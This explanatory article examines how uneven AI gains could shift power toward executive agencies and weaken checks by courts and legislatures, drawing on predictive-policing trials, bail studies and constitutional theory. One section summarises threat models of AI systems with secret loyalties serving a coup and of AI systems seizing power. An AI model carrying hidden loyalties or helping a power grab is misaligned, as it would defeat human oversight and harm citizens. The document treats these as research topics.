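# How advanced AI could shift power between state institutions and weaken democratic checks

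## Checks between state institutions and the claim that AI could weaken them

Most democracies have a separation of powers, in which a legislature makes laws and approves spending, an executive (ministers, agencies, police and armed forces) carries out the laws, and courts decide cases under them. They also have checks and balances, which are powers of one institution to block, correct, punish or expose what another does. For example, a court can annul an unlawful decision, a parliament can refuse a budget, and an auditor can publish what a ministry spent. Over the past decade, some legal scholars have argued that artificial intelligence could upset this arrangement without any constitutional amendment, because it may help some institutions far more than others.

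### Montesquieu and Madison

The classic account of why legislative, executive and judicial power should be separate comes from the French writer Montesquieu, in *Of the Constitution of England*, a chapter of his *Spirit of the Laws* (1748). He argues that rulers who both make and execute the laws can make tyrannical laws and execute them tyrannically. A judge who also legislates has arbitrary control over people's lives, and a judge who belongs to the executive can use its force against them.

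Montesquieu thought separating powers was not enough. People with power tend to push it as far as it will go, he wrote in a passage reprinted in the National Constitution Center's *Constitution 101 Resources*, so "power should be a check to power". In his model constitution, the executive can restrain the legislature, which would otherwise take whatever authority it pleased. The legislature cannot halt the executive, but it has the right, and "ought to have the means", to examine how officials have carried out its laws.

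Forty years later, while Americans were deciding whether to ratify their constitution, Madison (1788) considered in *The Federalist 51* how to make such a division last. He thought that written boundaries would fail. He feared "a gradual concentration of the several powers in the same department", and his remedy was to give the officials of each department both the legal means and a personal motive to resist the others. He argued that judges should hold office permanently, so that they soon stop feeling dependent on whoever appointed them. He also argued that the legislature should not control the pay of judges or of the president, because their independence in everything else would then be "merely nominal".

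Two further points in Madison's essay matter for the argument about AI. He thought the departments could not be equally strong and expected the legislature to dominate, so he wanted it split into two chambers and the executive fortified. He also wrote that the defence must be "commensurate to the danger of attack". It follows, though Madison did not say so, that a defence can become inadequate while its legal text stays the same, because the danger has grown or now comes from a department that the designers thought weak.

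An institutional balance, in this sense, is a distribution of powers and resources in which each main state institution can restrain the others. It doesn't require equal budgets or prestige. The balance can hold even if the police employ fifty times as many people as the courts, provided that judges can stop an unlawful search and the police obey them.

### Authority without capacity

A checking body is an institution whose task includes restraining another, such as a court, a legislature, an auditor or an ombudsman (an official who investigates citizens' complaints against the state). Besides legal authority, it needs to learn that something has happened, understand it, and have time to deal with it. Its review capacity, which no constitution fixes, is the number of decisions it can examine properly in a given time.

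The constitutional lawyer Reijer Passchier said in a Leiden University interview, *Legal expert Reijer Passchier on the law, Big Tech and Big Brother* (2022), that Dutch members of parliament have at most two staff members to help them monitor ministries with thousands of civil servants and enormous budgets. Overseers can lack understanding as well as time. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) recalls that Justice John Paul Stevens of the US Supreme Court admitted during deliberations over a technical emissions case, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." The Court had the power to rule against the agency but lacked what Caputo calls scrutability, meaning that outsiders can follow the reasons for a decision and identify who is responsible for it. Without scrutability, a court or legislature has nothing definite to review or punish.

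The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is a large-scale example of such a failure. The tax administration falsely accused people who received childcare benefits of fraud, sometimes in a discriminatory way. Parliament and the judges were both slow to grasp what was happening, and Passchier counts the administration's fraud-detection algorithms among the reasons. He says there were several others, so the case is better evidence that checking bodies with full authority can still miss a large wrong than evidence about AI in particular.

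This applies to parliamentary systems as much as to the United States, though the checks are in different places. In parliamentary democracies the executive is drawn from the legislature, and many of them are free countries. Montesquieu believed this arrangement would be "an end of liberty", since the same people would have a share in both powers, but these countries rely on other restraints. *Digitalisering en de (dis)balans binnen de trias politica* (Passchier, 2020) explains that in the Netherlands, government and parliament make laws jointly, ministers must account to parliament for their actions, and they must offer their resignation once the lower house has lost confidence in them.

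Those rules work only if the majority is willing to act against its own ministers. The Dutch report to FIDE (2023), a federation of European law associations, notes that party democracy and the complexity of the welfare state have changed the roles of government and parliament so much that some authors now count two powers, or even one, instead of three. Much of the everyday checking then falls to the opposition, the courts and independent watchdogs.

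*The Updated Rule of Law Checklist* (2025) is published by the Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law. It treats the choice between a parliamentary and a presidential system as political, but considers independent courts and effective constitutional review essential in either. It also lists human rights monitors, electoral bodies, local self-government and a civil service protected from arbitrary dismissal as possible checks. The commission made checks and balances a separate benchmark in this edition because the rule of law had deteriorated in a number of countries since 2016. It describes checks and effective government as reinforcing each other.

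### The argument in five premises

The claim about AI is easiest to test when broken into steps.

1. **AI improves some state functions sooner or further than others.** A state function is a kind of work the state does, such as detecting offences, judging cases, making laws or paying benefits. An improvement that is larger or earlier in one function than in others is an uneven capability gain.
2. **The institution that performs an improved function gains money, staff, data, tasks or legal powers.** This is a resource shift when these things move to it from another institution.
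3. **These gains let the institution influence the bodies that check it, or act beyond their reach.**
4. **Nothing brings those bodies back into step in time.**
5. **People can take each of these steps for ordinary reasons, without wanting unchecked power.**

If the first four hold, the balance between institutions fails even though the text of the constitution stays the same. The argument is weaker because it needs all four. Someone who gave each a 70 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones were true, would have to give all four together a chance of about 24 per cent. But the process can start in many places (a tax office, a border agency, a police force) and in many countries, so all four are more likely to hold somewhere than in any single agency.

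Each premise could be false. Premise 1 is false if AI helps judges and legislators about as much, and about as soon, as it helps the police. Premise 2 is false if legislatures treat a more efficient agency as a reason to cut its budget. Premises 1 and 2 could both hold without premise 3 being true, for example if an agency grew but still obeyed every court order. Premise 4 depends mostly on the words "in time". Courts and parliaments have always trailed behind the administration, and a lag of some years does little lasting harm if they can still catch up. The lag becomes a problem when the stronger institution can delay or prevent that.

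Even without premise 5, the balance could fail because people deliberately undermined it. Premise 5 adds that watching for such people would not be enough to prevent failure.

The five premises are not specific to the executive. If AI improved judging more than anything else, the same reasoning would suggest that courts could become too powerful. Most writers on the subject expect the executive to gain power first, but that is a separate hypothesis that needs its own evidence.

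In a hypothetical case, a country's police force buys a system that forecasts burglaries, and burglaries fall by a fifth. The courts have found no tool that helps as much with contested trials (premise 1). In response to the fall, the legislature raises the police budget and lets the force search phone-location and tax records (premise 2). Applications for search warrants double, so a judge has ten minutes for each instead of twenty, and only the police can explain the forecasts behind them. A legislative committee wonders whether the fall in burglaries is real, but it has to ask the police, who hold the figures. When one member proposes cutting the force's budget, the police reply with an estimate of the extra burglaries to expect in her district (premise 3). The legislature funds more judges and an auditor, but recruitment takes three years. In that time the force replaces its software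 twice, and patrol rosters, bail hearings and the governing party's manifesto all come to depend on the forecasts (premise 4). The police chief wanted fewer burglaries, the legislators wanted safe streets and re-election, and the judges wanted to get through their caseloads (premise 5). Nobody has broken a law, and the court can still refuse any warrant, but it seldom has the time or information to find a reason to do so.

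### How this differs from a coup, from repression and from AI takeover

Much of the writing on AI and concentrated power is about people who want that power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) is the fullest treatment. It describes three ways a small group, or even one person, could seize a state: replacing soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to a leader, building AI systems with secret loyalties, or keeping the strongest AI capabilities for weapons, strategy and hacking to themselves. Forethought said all three depended on AI much more advanced than the systems of April 2025. The burglary case does not require AI that advanced, and no one in it seizes power.

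The two are less separate than this suggests. Forethought points out that leaders would have reasons to want loyal AI staff for their immediate work, even if they had no plan to take power later, so premise 5 also applies in a coup scenario. Seizing power would also be easier in a state whose courts and parliament had already fallen behind.

Deliberate repression is a separate case. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) observes that a state with sufficiently advanced AI might predict and shut down unrest before it could put pressure on institutions. A government that buys cameras and software for that purpose has already decided to escape pressure from its critics. Under the five premises, by contrast, a government might buy the same equipment to catch burglars, with courts and legislators approving each purchase.

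The claim also does not require AI systems with aims of their own. *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, treats AI systems seizing power as a different problem from people concentrating it, and the five premises concern the second. The software in the invented police force does what its operators ask. 80,000 Hours shares one of the claim's assumptions, that present checks suit a world of "much more even levels of capabilities".

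These differences affect which safeguards would help. Forethought recommends audits for secret loyalties and rules that stop AI systems from assisting a coup. Neither would help in the burglary case, where nobody misuses the system. Forethought also recommends building technical expertise within the legislature, which would help against both dangers.

### Who has made the argument

Early work on generative AI and democracy rarely covered the balance of power between state institutions. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024) deals chiefly with voters' information, persuasion and elections, and mentions shifts in the balance of power only briefly. Dutch lawyers had already been studying the question for some years. Corien Prins wrote about the "digital imbalance" between the three powers in 2016. In 2020, Passchier argued more fully that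 the executive benefits from digital technology while courts and parliament lag behind, and that opaque systems make the executive harder to check. He also argued that a true balance had disappeared long before, as the welfare state and then security policy enlarged the administration while parliament stayed nearly the same size. The effect of AI is therefore hard to isolate, since it would add to an existing shift toward the executive. Passchier later presented his argument to the Dutch parliament's committee on digital affairs, according to Leiden University's *More control over digital implementation of legislation* (2025).

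The main recent American version of this claim comes from *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*. In it, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) suspect that existing checks rest on technological assumptions that AI will displace. One of their examples is official action completed too quickly for any court to intervene. Their version relies more on presidential control than the five premises do, because they expect AI staff to obey where human officials might refuse or leak. They present the idea as a hypothesis and a research agenda, and they acknowledge that the best AI systems had not yet transformed the executive branch. Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey of Boston University go further, arguing that the design of AI systems is itself incompatible with institutions such as the rule of law, universities and a free press, and that the harm does not necessarily come from misuse, according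 to *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions* (Hendrix, 2026).

Lawyers have made these arguments with little measurement to support them so far, and some people who accept the diagnosis expect a different outcome. Caputo argues that government needs expertise to deal with new technology but that this expertise makes government harder to oversee, a problem he traces to 1887, when Congress created an expert commission to regulate the railroads. US federal agencies have reported 3,611 uses of AI. Yet Caputo thinks AI could also ease the problem by letting courts and legislatures query enormous records at a small fraction of the present cost. If he is right, and if courts and legislatures adopt the tools, premise 4 of the argument fails.

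## Predicting crime and why some state functions gain from AI first

Under premise 1, AI improves some state functions sooner or more than others. The usual example is crime prediction, which means estimating statistically where offences will occur, or who will offend, be arrested or miss a court date. Police forces and courts have used such estimates for more than a decade, long enough for researchers to run randomised trials, and the results are more modest than the technology's reputation suggests.

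### What makes a function easy to improve

AI can improve a state function more easily when the state has many records about it, officials make the same kind of decision repeatedly, someone can soon score the result, and one person can order everyone who does the work to use the tool.

Deciding where to send burglary patrols has all of these features. A police force has years of burglary reports with times and addresses, and several times a day it decides where to send cars. By the next morning it knows whether anyone reported a burglary in the places it picked. A chief who likes the software can tell every officer to follow it.

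Courts also have enormous archives and decide cases all day, but a judge doesn't find out the next morning whether a ruling on a disputed contract was correct. A reversal on appeal shows only that other judges disagreed, and many losing parties never appeal. Nor can anyone order independent judges to follow a recommendation. Legislatures are in a harder position still, because they pass far fewer laws than the police make patrol decisions, and no two laws are alike. Members who voted on opposite sides of a tax cut may look at the same figures ten years later and still disagree about whether it worked, because they wanted different things from it.

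These are features of tasks, though, and every institution has a mixture of tasks. Routine forecasting should improve first, whichever institution does it, so courts may gain as well as the police. When a court sets bail, for example, there is a fairly good measure of success, since the defendant either comes back to court or doesn't. Some police work, such as calming a family quarrel, has no good measure.

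### How a risk score is built

Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*, borrowed a model from earthquake research, where one shock makes aftershocks nearby more likely. They divided police areas in Los Angeles and the English county of Kent into squares of 150 by 150 metres, and gave each square n an expected rate of crime at time t:

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

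Here μₙ is the square's background rate, which comes from the previous 365 days of crime reports. The sum runs over all earlier crimes in the square, at times tᵢ, each of which raises the risk for a while. The parameter θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime directly sets off, and ω controls how quickly the extra risk fades.

Suppose a square has a background rate of 0.02 burglaries a day, θ is 0.1 and ω is 0.1 per day (these numbers are invented). The day after a burglary, the expected rate is about 0.029. A month later it has fallen almost to the background rate, at 0.0205. The software repeated this calculation at 4 a.m. every day, ranked the squares and put the top twenty for each shift on a map for the officers.

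Later software used more kinds of data. *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) used HunchLab, which could combine past crime with the day of the week, household incomes, rents, vacant houses, and distances to schools and hospitals. HunchLab builds a decision tree, a series of questions about a square that ends in a guess about whether a crime will happen there. It then builds several hundred more trees, each to correct the mistakes of the one before. A last step turns the result into an expected number of crimes for each square.

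Scores for people work in a similar way, but use facts about a person instead of a square. The Chicago police based their "Strategic Subject List" on research showing that homicide victims had often been arrested with other victims. The model counted a person's direct links to earlier victims (an arrest in the same incident) and links through one other person, then converted the counts into a risk of being killed.

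### Trials on the street

If police patrol a place where software correctly forecasts a crime, they may deter the crime and make the forecast look wrong. Mohler and colleagues compared forecasting software with professional crime analysts, who chose the same number of map squares. To keep patrols from affecting the results, they scored each set of predictions on days when officers had not received it. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, the software's squares contained 4.7 per cent of the crimes and the analyst's 2.1 per cent. In Maidstone, in Kent, the figures were 9.8 and 6.8 per cent. Random squares would have contained about 1 per cent in Southwest and 0.1 per cent in Maidstone.

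The software correctly predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as many crimes as analysts who spent hours a day on the task, but it still missed more than nine crimes in ten. In Southwest, 97 per cent of the squares it picked reappeared the next day and 62 per cent were still there a month later, while the analyst kept only 27 per cent from one day to the next. The analyst followed recent crimes, while the software mostly picked places where crime had been high for a year. A simple list of long-term trouble spots might have achieved much of the same improvement.

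Accurate predictions are only useful to the police if they lead to less crime. In the Los Angeles field trial, a coin-toss procedure decided each day whether officers would get the software's map or the analyst's, and the officers did not know there were two kinds. Mohler and colleagues associated patrols using the software's maps with an average fall of 7.4 per cent in crime. Patrols using the analysts' maps had less than half that effect, and it was not statistically significant. A significant effect for one map and a smaller, non-significant one for the other do not establish that the two maps differ in effect. According to *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, a July 2026 review by the R Street Institute, a think tank, several of the researchers also had a financial stake in PredPol, the company that sold the software, and stricter tests have given more modest results.

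The Philadelphia trial is one of these. Ratcliffe and colleagues randomly divided twenty police districts into four groups. One carried on as usual. In another, officers heard about the predicted areas at roll-call. The other two groups had a dedicated car for those areas, marked in one group and unmarked in the other. With marked cars, property crime in the predicted areas was 31 per cent lower than expected. However, plausible effects ranged from a 73 per cent fall to a 78 per cent rise, so the result is consistent with either a large benefit or a large harm. The other two approaches made no notable difference to property crime, and none of the three clearly reduced violent crime.

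The trial had so little statistical power because crime is rare in a small area over eight hours. In the districts that carried on as usual, about 40 per cent of shifts in the property-crime phase had no property crime anywhere in the district. The software still had to select three squares. Together with the squares around them, these covered about 7 per cent of a district and contained about 14 per cent of its property crime, twice what would be expected by chance. Ratcliffe and colleagues had limited the software for the experiment, so it would probably do better in normal use. Even so, they suspected that current data and analysis could not support forecasting at the scale of a city block.

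Other trials found no benefit. The *Evaluation of the Shreveport Predictive Policing Experiment, Final Report* (2014), on a programme in Louisiana, found no statistical evidence that crime fell further in districts with predictions than in those without. *How crime data incompleteness shapes ethnic disparities in predictive policing* (Jiang, Liberatore and Preece, 2026) reviews the field and describes a trial in Montevideo, the capital of Uruguay. Galiani and Jaitman randomly gave some precincts software from the United States, left others with their local analysts, and found no significant difference in crime. The Montevideo trial is more telling for premise 1 because it compared the software with analysts. Police already knew that crime clusters in certain places and that patrols there help, so AI adds only the difference between its map and the one they would have drawn anyway, which may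 be small.

### Two predictions in Chicago

Chicago's list of people did badly in a different way. According to slides from a National Academies workshop, it contained 426 names during an evaluation in 2013 and 2014. Three of the city's 405 homicide victims over that time were on the list.

Three of the 426 people on the list were among the 405 victims. If the 426 had been picked at random from the city's roughly 2.7 million people, they would have included about 0.06 victims on average. People on the list therefore faced nearly fifty times the average risk, although three deaths are too few to make that figure reliable. Yet the list missed the other 402 victims, and 423 of the people on it were not killed. An estimate can therefore be far better than chance and still be almost useless for deciding whom to visit.

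The police kept the list secret. A long legal fight revealed that it included people who had never been charged with a serious crime, according to *Watching the Watchers*, an article promoting a later and very different Chicago study. That study, which began as Rotaru and colleagues' *Long-range Event-level Prediction and Response Simulation for Urban Crime and Global Terrorism* (2019), left out individuals. It treated the city's public crime log as many streams of events, one for each type of crime in each small area, and trained a model to learn which streams help predict which others. For example, thefts in one place might tend to come before assaults a few streets away. The model forecasts single crimes about a week ahead, to within two city blocks and one or two days.

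No police department had deployed the model when *Evidence of What, for Whom?* (Ziosi and Pruss, 2024) examined the debate around it, so its effect on crime is unknown. Rotaru and colleagues also used the model to study the police. They changed crime rates in the model and looked at how the other streams, including enforcement, would respond. The results suggested that when resources were short, the police put wealthier neighbourhoods first and enforced less in the rest of the city. The researchers proposed moving patrols to where the need was greatest.

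This second use counts against premise 1, or at least a simple version of it. The data are public, and the code is open and runs on a moderately powerful computer. A city auditor or council committee could use the model to investigate why the police neglect some districts, without relying on the police for the answer.

### The New York bail study

The best-known evidence that AI can outdo officials is a 2018 study by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues of judges' decisions in New York City about which defendants to release before trial. They used records of 758,027 people arrested between 2008 and 2013, and trained a model of the same family as HunchLab's to predict who would fail to appear in court. The model relied on facts available to the judge, such as the current charge and the defendant's criminal record. They tested it on more than 100,000 other cases.

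*The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy* reports that, in simulations, missed court dates and re-arrests would fall by 14.4 to 24.7 per cent if the model jailed as many people as the judges had. If it kept missed dates and re-arrests at the judges' level instead, it could jail 18.5 to 41.9 per cent fewer people. In one version with no increase in either, 40.8 per cent fewer Black defendants and 44.6 per cent fewer Hispanic defendants would have gone to jail. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein attributes much of the gap between the model and the judges to judges giving too much weight to the current charge, which makes them too lenient with high-risk people facing minor charges and too harsh with low-risk people facing serious ones.

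When a judge jails someone, nobody finds out what that person would have done if released, so the model learns only from the people whom judges let go. Suppose two defendants look identical on paper, but the judge jails one of them after hearing him threaten a witness in the corridor. The other goes home and behaves well. The model has no data on the threat, so it rates people with this record as safe and doesn't account for the judge's reason for jailing the first defendant.

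Kleinberg and colleagues partly addressed this problem by using the fact that some judges are stricter than others even though they see similar cases. They began with the people whom lenient judges had released, so that every outcome was known. The model then chose more people from this group to jail until it was as strict as the stricter judges, and the researchers compared the results. This method works well for adding people to jail, but it can't show what would happen if the model released someone whom even the lenient judges had jailed, so the simulations have to use estimates for those people.

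A judge who releases a risky defendant may have misjudged the risk, or may have accepted it because the man has three children and would lose his job. Ashesh Rambachan later reanalysed the New York decisions with a method meant to separate errors from preferences and private information. He estimates that at least 20 per cent of the judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. This is consistent with the data showing no mistakes by most judges. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90 per cent of the judges in the bail system they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

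The simulated gains in court are larger than most of the gains found in the patrol trials, which fits the idea that the type of task matters more than the institution. But predicting missed hearings better does not make a court better at restraining the police. Deciding whether officers had lawful grounds for a search is a different task, and nobody has a comparably large set of scored examples for it.

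### Arrests are a poor measure of crime

All these systems learn from official records, which are incomplete. Victims do not report every offence, and the police do not detect every offence or record all those they detect. The gaps are not random, because trust in the police and the number of officers on the street vary between neighbourhoods. They therefore do more damage than random gaps, which would mostly just add noise.

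Imagine two neighbourhoods, each with 100 people who regularly carry illegal drugs. The police search four times as many people in the first, and so they make 40 arrests there and 10 in the second. A model trained on these arrests predicts 40 and 10 for the following year. The police search as before, and the new figures are 40 and 10. By the usual test the model is perfect, but it has learned nothing about drugs. It has learned where the police go. (If the police then moved more officers to the first neighbourhood, the figures would drift further apart.)

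The problem is worse for some predictions than for others. The trials in Los Angeles concentrated on burglary and car crime, and people usually notice when a car is stolen. In the bail study, missed court dates are a safer measure than re-arrests, because courts record missed dates themselves, while re-arrests depend partly on police attention. The researchers in the Chicago forecasting study left out events that officers had initiated, except serious violent crimes. *Watching the Watchers* concedes that this does not remove every bias.

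Missing reports can also hide a neighbourhood that needs help. Jiang and colleagues took Chicago crime records from 2022 to 2024, deleted some from chosen communities, and retrained a recent forecasting model on the rest. When they removed records from a community with an ethnic majority, the model generally predicted too little crime for that group across the city, though mainly Asian communities were an exception. Deleting records from mainly Black communities caused the largest shifts. The experiment measured forecasting errors, not actual patrols, and the complete records used as the standard have gaps of their own. Still, it shows that bad data can leave a group with too few police as well as too many.

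Jiang and colleagues also cite work by Buil-Gil and colleagues suggesting that crime figures for very small areas may be more vulnerable to such bias than figures for larger ones. This is a problem for a technology whose selling point is precision. Newer forecasting models keep improving on older ones, by up to 21 per cent in one comparison, but researchers score them against recorded crime. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better predicting what police record, rather than what crime occurs. For premise 1, this means that part of the apparent gain in capability could be false. A legislature that sees only the recorded figures may not notice, and may reward a false gain as it would a real one.

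### What police were buying in 2025 and 2026

Governments are still pursuing crime prediction despite mixed trial results. In August 2025 the UK government announced an AI-supported crime map of England and Wales, planned for use by 2030, that would predict where knife crime was likely and spot early signs of anti-social behaviour. The first £4 million was for a prototype due in April 2026, using data from police, councils and social services, according to Biometric Update's *UK govt building on live facial recognition, announces predictive policing prototype*.

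The news site 404 Media found that US Border Patrol units were using Americans' financial activity and other data to pick out drivers who were not suspected of any specific crime. The units passed the results to local police, who pulled the drivers over, Cushing and Masnick write on the technology blog Techdirt. The resulting data is incomplete in the same way as the bail data, because police learn only what was in the cars they stopped. Unless they also stop a random sample for comparison, they cannot know whether the predictions are better than guessing.

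The UK has put much more money into paperwork than into that prototype. In June 2026 it launched a national centre with £75 million over three years, according to the UK government's *PoliceAI to speed up investigations and fight crime*. In its first year the centre was to help officers sort, summarise and disclose digital evidence, starting with trials in up to ten forces and extending to all forces in 2027. In an early test, police got through 800 hours of footage from a kidnapping case in three hours, and the suspect pleaded guilty early. Katz (2026), in *Crime and Policing Bill*, a letter from a government whip to another member of the House of Lords, credits one transcription tool with saving an estimated 33,000 hours of investigators' time. Tools under development with the American company Palantir would let investigators use AI to analyse mobile phone data, according to Computer Weekly's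 *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* (2026).

Most of these figures come from a government promoting its own programme, and time saved is easier to count than evidence missed. But it is plausible that the tools save time. Burglaries are hard to predict however good the software is, because whether a burglar goes out on a given night depends on things no database holds. Footage and documents, by contrast, already exist, and someone has to go through them. Police can probably expect the earliest gains in reading, watching and writing, which also take up much of the time of courts and legislatures.

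### Does AI favour the executive?

O'Keefe and colleagues hypothesize that, without countermeasures, further progress in AI will strengthen the executive at the expense of Congress and the courts. Several of their reasons are about power more than performance. Fast-moving threats from AI could lead presidents to rely more on emergency powers. Persuasive AI could amplify a president's voice, and national-security secrecy could cover systems that are already hard to understand. Another such reason is that they expect AI staff to be obedient.

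Other reasons bear more directly on premise 1. The executive does more than the other branches, so it has more uses for AI, including surveillance and automated law enforcement. It can also act as one body, while Congress is "a 'they' not an 'it'" and divides along party lines. O'Keefe and colleagues also regard present-day AI as a centralising technology. Data centres and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) are easier to control from one place than the skills of millions of people.

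The point about the number of tasks follows almost directly from counting them, and it would hold in almost any country. But it doesn't show that AI would improve each task more than it would improve a judge's or a legislator's. The point about unity is weaker where independent watchdogs do much of the checking, as in many parliamentary systems, because an audit office has one head, who can introduce new software about as easily as a police chief can. Centralisation matters most for secret or specialised systems, since for ordinary work a parliament's research service can subscribe to the same commercial model as a ministry.

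AI systems now do legal research, drafting and document analysis well, which weakens the earlier account of which functions are easy to improve. A language model trained on vast amounts of general text can summarise a case file without first learning from thousands of scored rulings. The British police tools, for example, include software for disclosure, which means working out what material the prosecution must give to the defence. This is as much a legal task as a police one, and software that helps an officer do it could help a defence lawyer or a judge's assistant find what the officer left out. A parliamentary clerk could use similar software to search 4,000 pages of a ministry's contracts for anything that contradicts what the minister told a committee.

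O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that keeping the constitutional balance may require AI for the other branches, especially the courts, to advance faster than it otherwise would. They also ask what would happen to judges' traditional deference to the executive if AI gave courts comparable expertise. The Supreme Court had already weakened that deference in 2024, when *Loper Bright* ended judges' duty to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. A court that no longer needed an agency's technical expertise would have one less reason to defer to it, so AI would move power towards the judges.

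The executive will probably gain first, more firmly because it can adopt the tools sooner. British ministers could fund a centre, choose up to ten police forces for trials and plan to extend the tools to every force a year later, but a justice minister who ordered judges to use a particular system would be interfering with the courts. *The Challenges of Artificial Judicial Decision-Making for Liberal Democracy* warns that moving decisions from judges to advanced AI could itself threaten judicial independence. AI also doesn't make every court a stronger check. The same work mentions that China has put more than 100 robots in courts to give the public legal advice. They may well help the people who ask, but Chinese courts remain under the Communist Party's leadership.

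The consequences of a mistake also differ. A tool that overlooks some footage can still help an investigator, because often nobody would have watched that footage otherwise. But a judge who signs a ruling that cites an invented precedent gives the losing side a ground for appeal. Courts therefore have good reason to check the output line by line, which uses up some of the time the tool was supposed to save.

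## How a more capable agency attracts money, data and legal powers

An agency that gets better at its work grows only if others vote it more money, assign it new tasks, share records with it or pass laws that expand its powers. They could just as well decide that a more efficient agency needs fewer resources. Under Premise 2, these decisions should mostly favor the agency.

### Four routes

Agencies can win larger budgets by showing measurable results. In July 2025 the Metropolitan Police, London's main force, reported that it had made 1,000 arrests using live facial recognition, in which cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a list of wanted people. The Independent's *Met Police set to increase use of facial recognition technology* reports that 773 of these arrests had led to a charge or caution. A police chief can cite such figures when negotiating a budget. Courts have no comparable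 measure of fair trials, and an audit office can count the money it recovers but not the waste that ministries avoid because they expect an audit.

Governments can give new tasks to whoever is able to do them. If a government wants to find people who claim the same benefit in two cities, it will probably give the job to the office that already matches records. In the United States, the executive has pressed its agencies since 2025 to adopt AI faster, and guidance from the president's budget office requires them to have chief AI officers. By spring 2026 agencies had reported 445 "high-impact" uses, which are subject to minimum rules for managing risk. But Caputo finds that agencies have not redesigned their processes around digital technology and are falling further behind private companies. A contractor may therefore be the most able to do a new task, in which case the agency would keep the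 legal authority while the company got much of the money and expertise.

Data collected for one purpose can lead agencies to ask for more. A city that installs cameras to manage traffic has little reason to store passport photographs. Once software can search the footage for faces, the police have a reason to ask for the photographs, and then for cameras in streets without much traffic.

Finally, legislatures can widen powers that appear to work. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues that governments keep using AI systems introduced in an emergency after the emergency ends, so exceptional powers become routine. Its examples include contact-tracing apps, expanded predictive policing and automated refusals of benefits. It recommends sunset clauses, which end such a system on a set date. But a legislature can renew the system, and a member who votes against renewal may be blamed for the next crime.

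Only some of these gains are resource shifts. When a legislature has a fixed sum to spend, giving more to the police leaves less for others. But a tax office that shares its records with the police still has them. Legal powers vary too. A law that lets officers search phone records without a warrant takes a task away from judges, while a law that lets them fly drones may take nothing from anyone.

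An agency's budget can also affect whether it adopts AI. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) describes welfare states with tight budgets, heavy debts and voters tired of red tape, and says generative AI appears to offer them a solution. An agency may adopt AI because its funding was cut, so a correlation between AI use and funding would not by itself show how AI affected agencies' budgets.

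### A tax model that found fraud and changed little

A more capable agency seems to attract money and legal powers when a better tool first produces better results. But in a field study in India, results barely changed even though the tool worked.

Some people evade tax through firms that exist only on paper. Mahajan, Mittal and Reich (2018), in slides on an earlier simulation with value added tax in Delhi, called a physical visit the gold standard for detecting such a firm. But visits take a lot of staff time, and inspectors are scarce, especially in low-income countries. Using a model to choose which firms to visit should therefore be valuable.

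In *Is Model Accuracy Enough?*, Barwahwala, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) trained a model on several years of tax returns from an Indian state and used it to choose firms for inspection. The model did well in simulation and remained accurate when inspectors went to look for the firms. For comparison, the researchers withheld a randomly chosen group of firms from inspection. The inspections did not significantly increase either the number of fraudulent registrations cancelled or the tax recovered, though the result doesn't rule out a modest gain.

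Barwahwala and colleagues give two reasons, selection bias and the difficulty of fitting the model into the department's existing systems. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes the second problem in more detail. An inspector's confirmation that a firm did not exist had no effect on its owners until someone cancelled the registration. The department followed up on these findings late and inconsistently because it had no clear process for tracking the model's warnings and acting on them.

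The study is good evidence that capability doesn't automatically produce results, but weaker evidence that it doesn't attract money. Without the withheld group, the department could have reported how many bogus firms its inspectors had confirmed, and a finance ministry might well have rewarded it. Budgets can follow reported results as long as the people who set them believe the figures. The Metropolitan Police's 1,000 arrests are a similar figure, because officers might have found some of those people anyway, and how many can't be worked out from the total.

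A department can also fix its procedures. Bullock and colleagues use the Indian case to explain why the benefits of AI arrive late, and they expect AI's effects to grow over the medium and long term. In the meantime, a slow tax department gives its overseers time to catch up, which is relevant to premise 4.

### What happens to a budget when the work gets cheaper

Suppose AI halves the cost of searching an hour of camera footage. Police spending on searches could then rise or fall, depending on how many more searches the government wants at the lower price. Economists call this response the elasticity of demand, written here as e.

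Let P be the cost of one unit of work, starting at 1. If the quantity demanded is P^(−e), total spending is cost times quantity:

P × P^(−e) = P^(1−e)

When P falls from 1 to 0.5, the results are as follows.

| Elasticity e | Change in output | Change in spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | −50% |
| 0.5 | +41% | −29% |
| 1 | +100% | none |
| 1.5 | +183% | +41% |

If e is 1.5, the government wants 2.83 times as many searches when the price halves, so its bill rises by 41 per cent. If e is 0.5, it wants only 1.41 times as many, and its bill falls by 29 per cent.

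These values are illustrations, not estimates for any real agency, but some functions clearly belong nearer one end of the table. Cheaper processing will not lead many more people to apply for passports, so e for passports is probably close to zero, and a finance ministry can take most of the saving. Surveillance has no such limit, since there is always another street to watch or another tax return to compare with a bank account. Budgets also tend to be based on the previous year's. An agency that keeps its old budget after its costs halve is in the third row, and it does twice as much work even though nobody voted to expand it.

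Output grows in every row except the first, including the row where e is 0.5 and spending falls. An agency's reach can therefore expand while its budget shrinks. This matters because the public and the courts deal with what an agency does, not what it costs. A parliamentary committee that watched only the accounts would see spending fall by nearly a third and might conclude that there was less to oversee, even though the agency was making 41 per cent more decisions.

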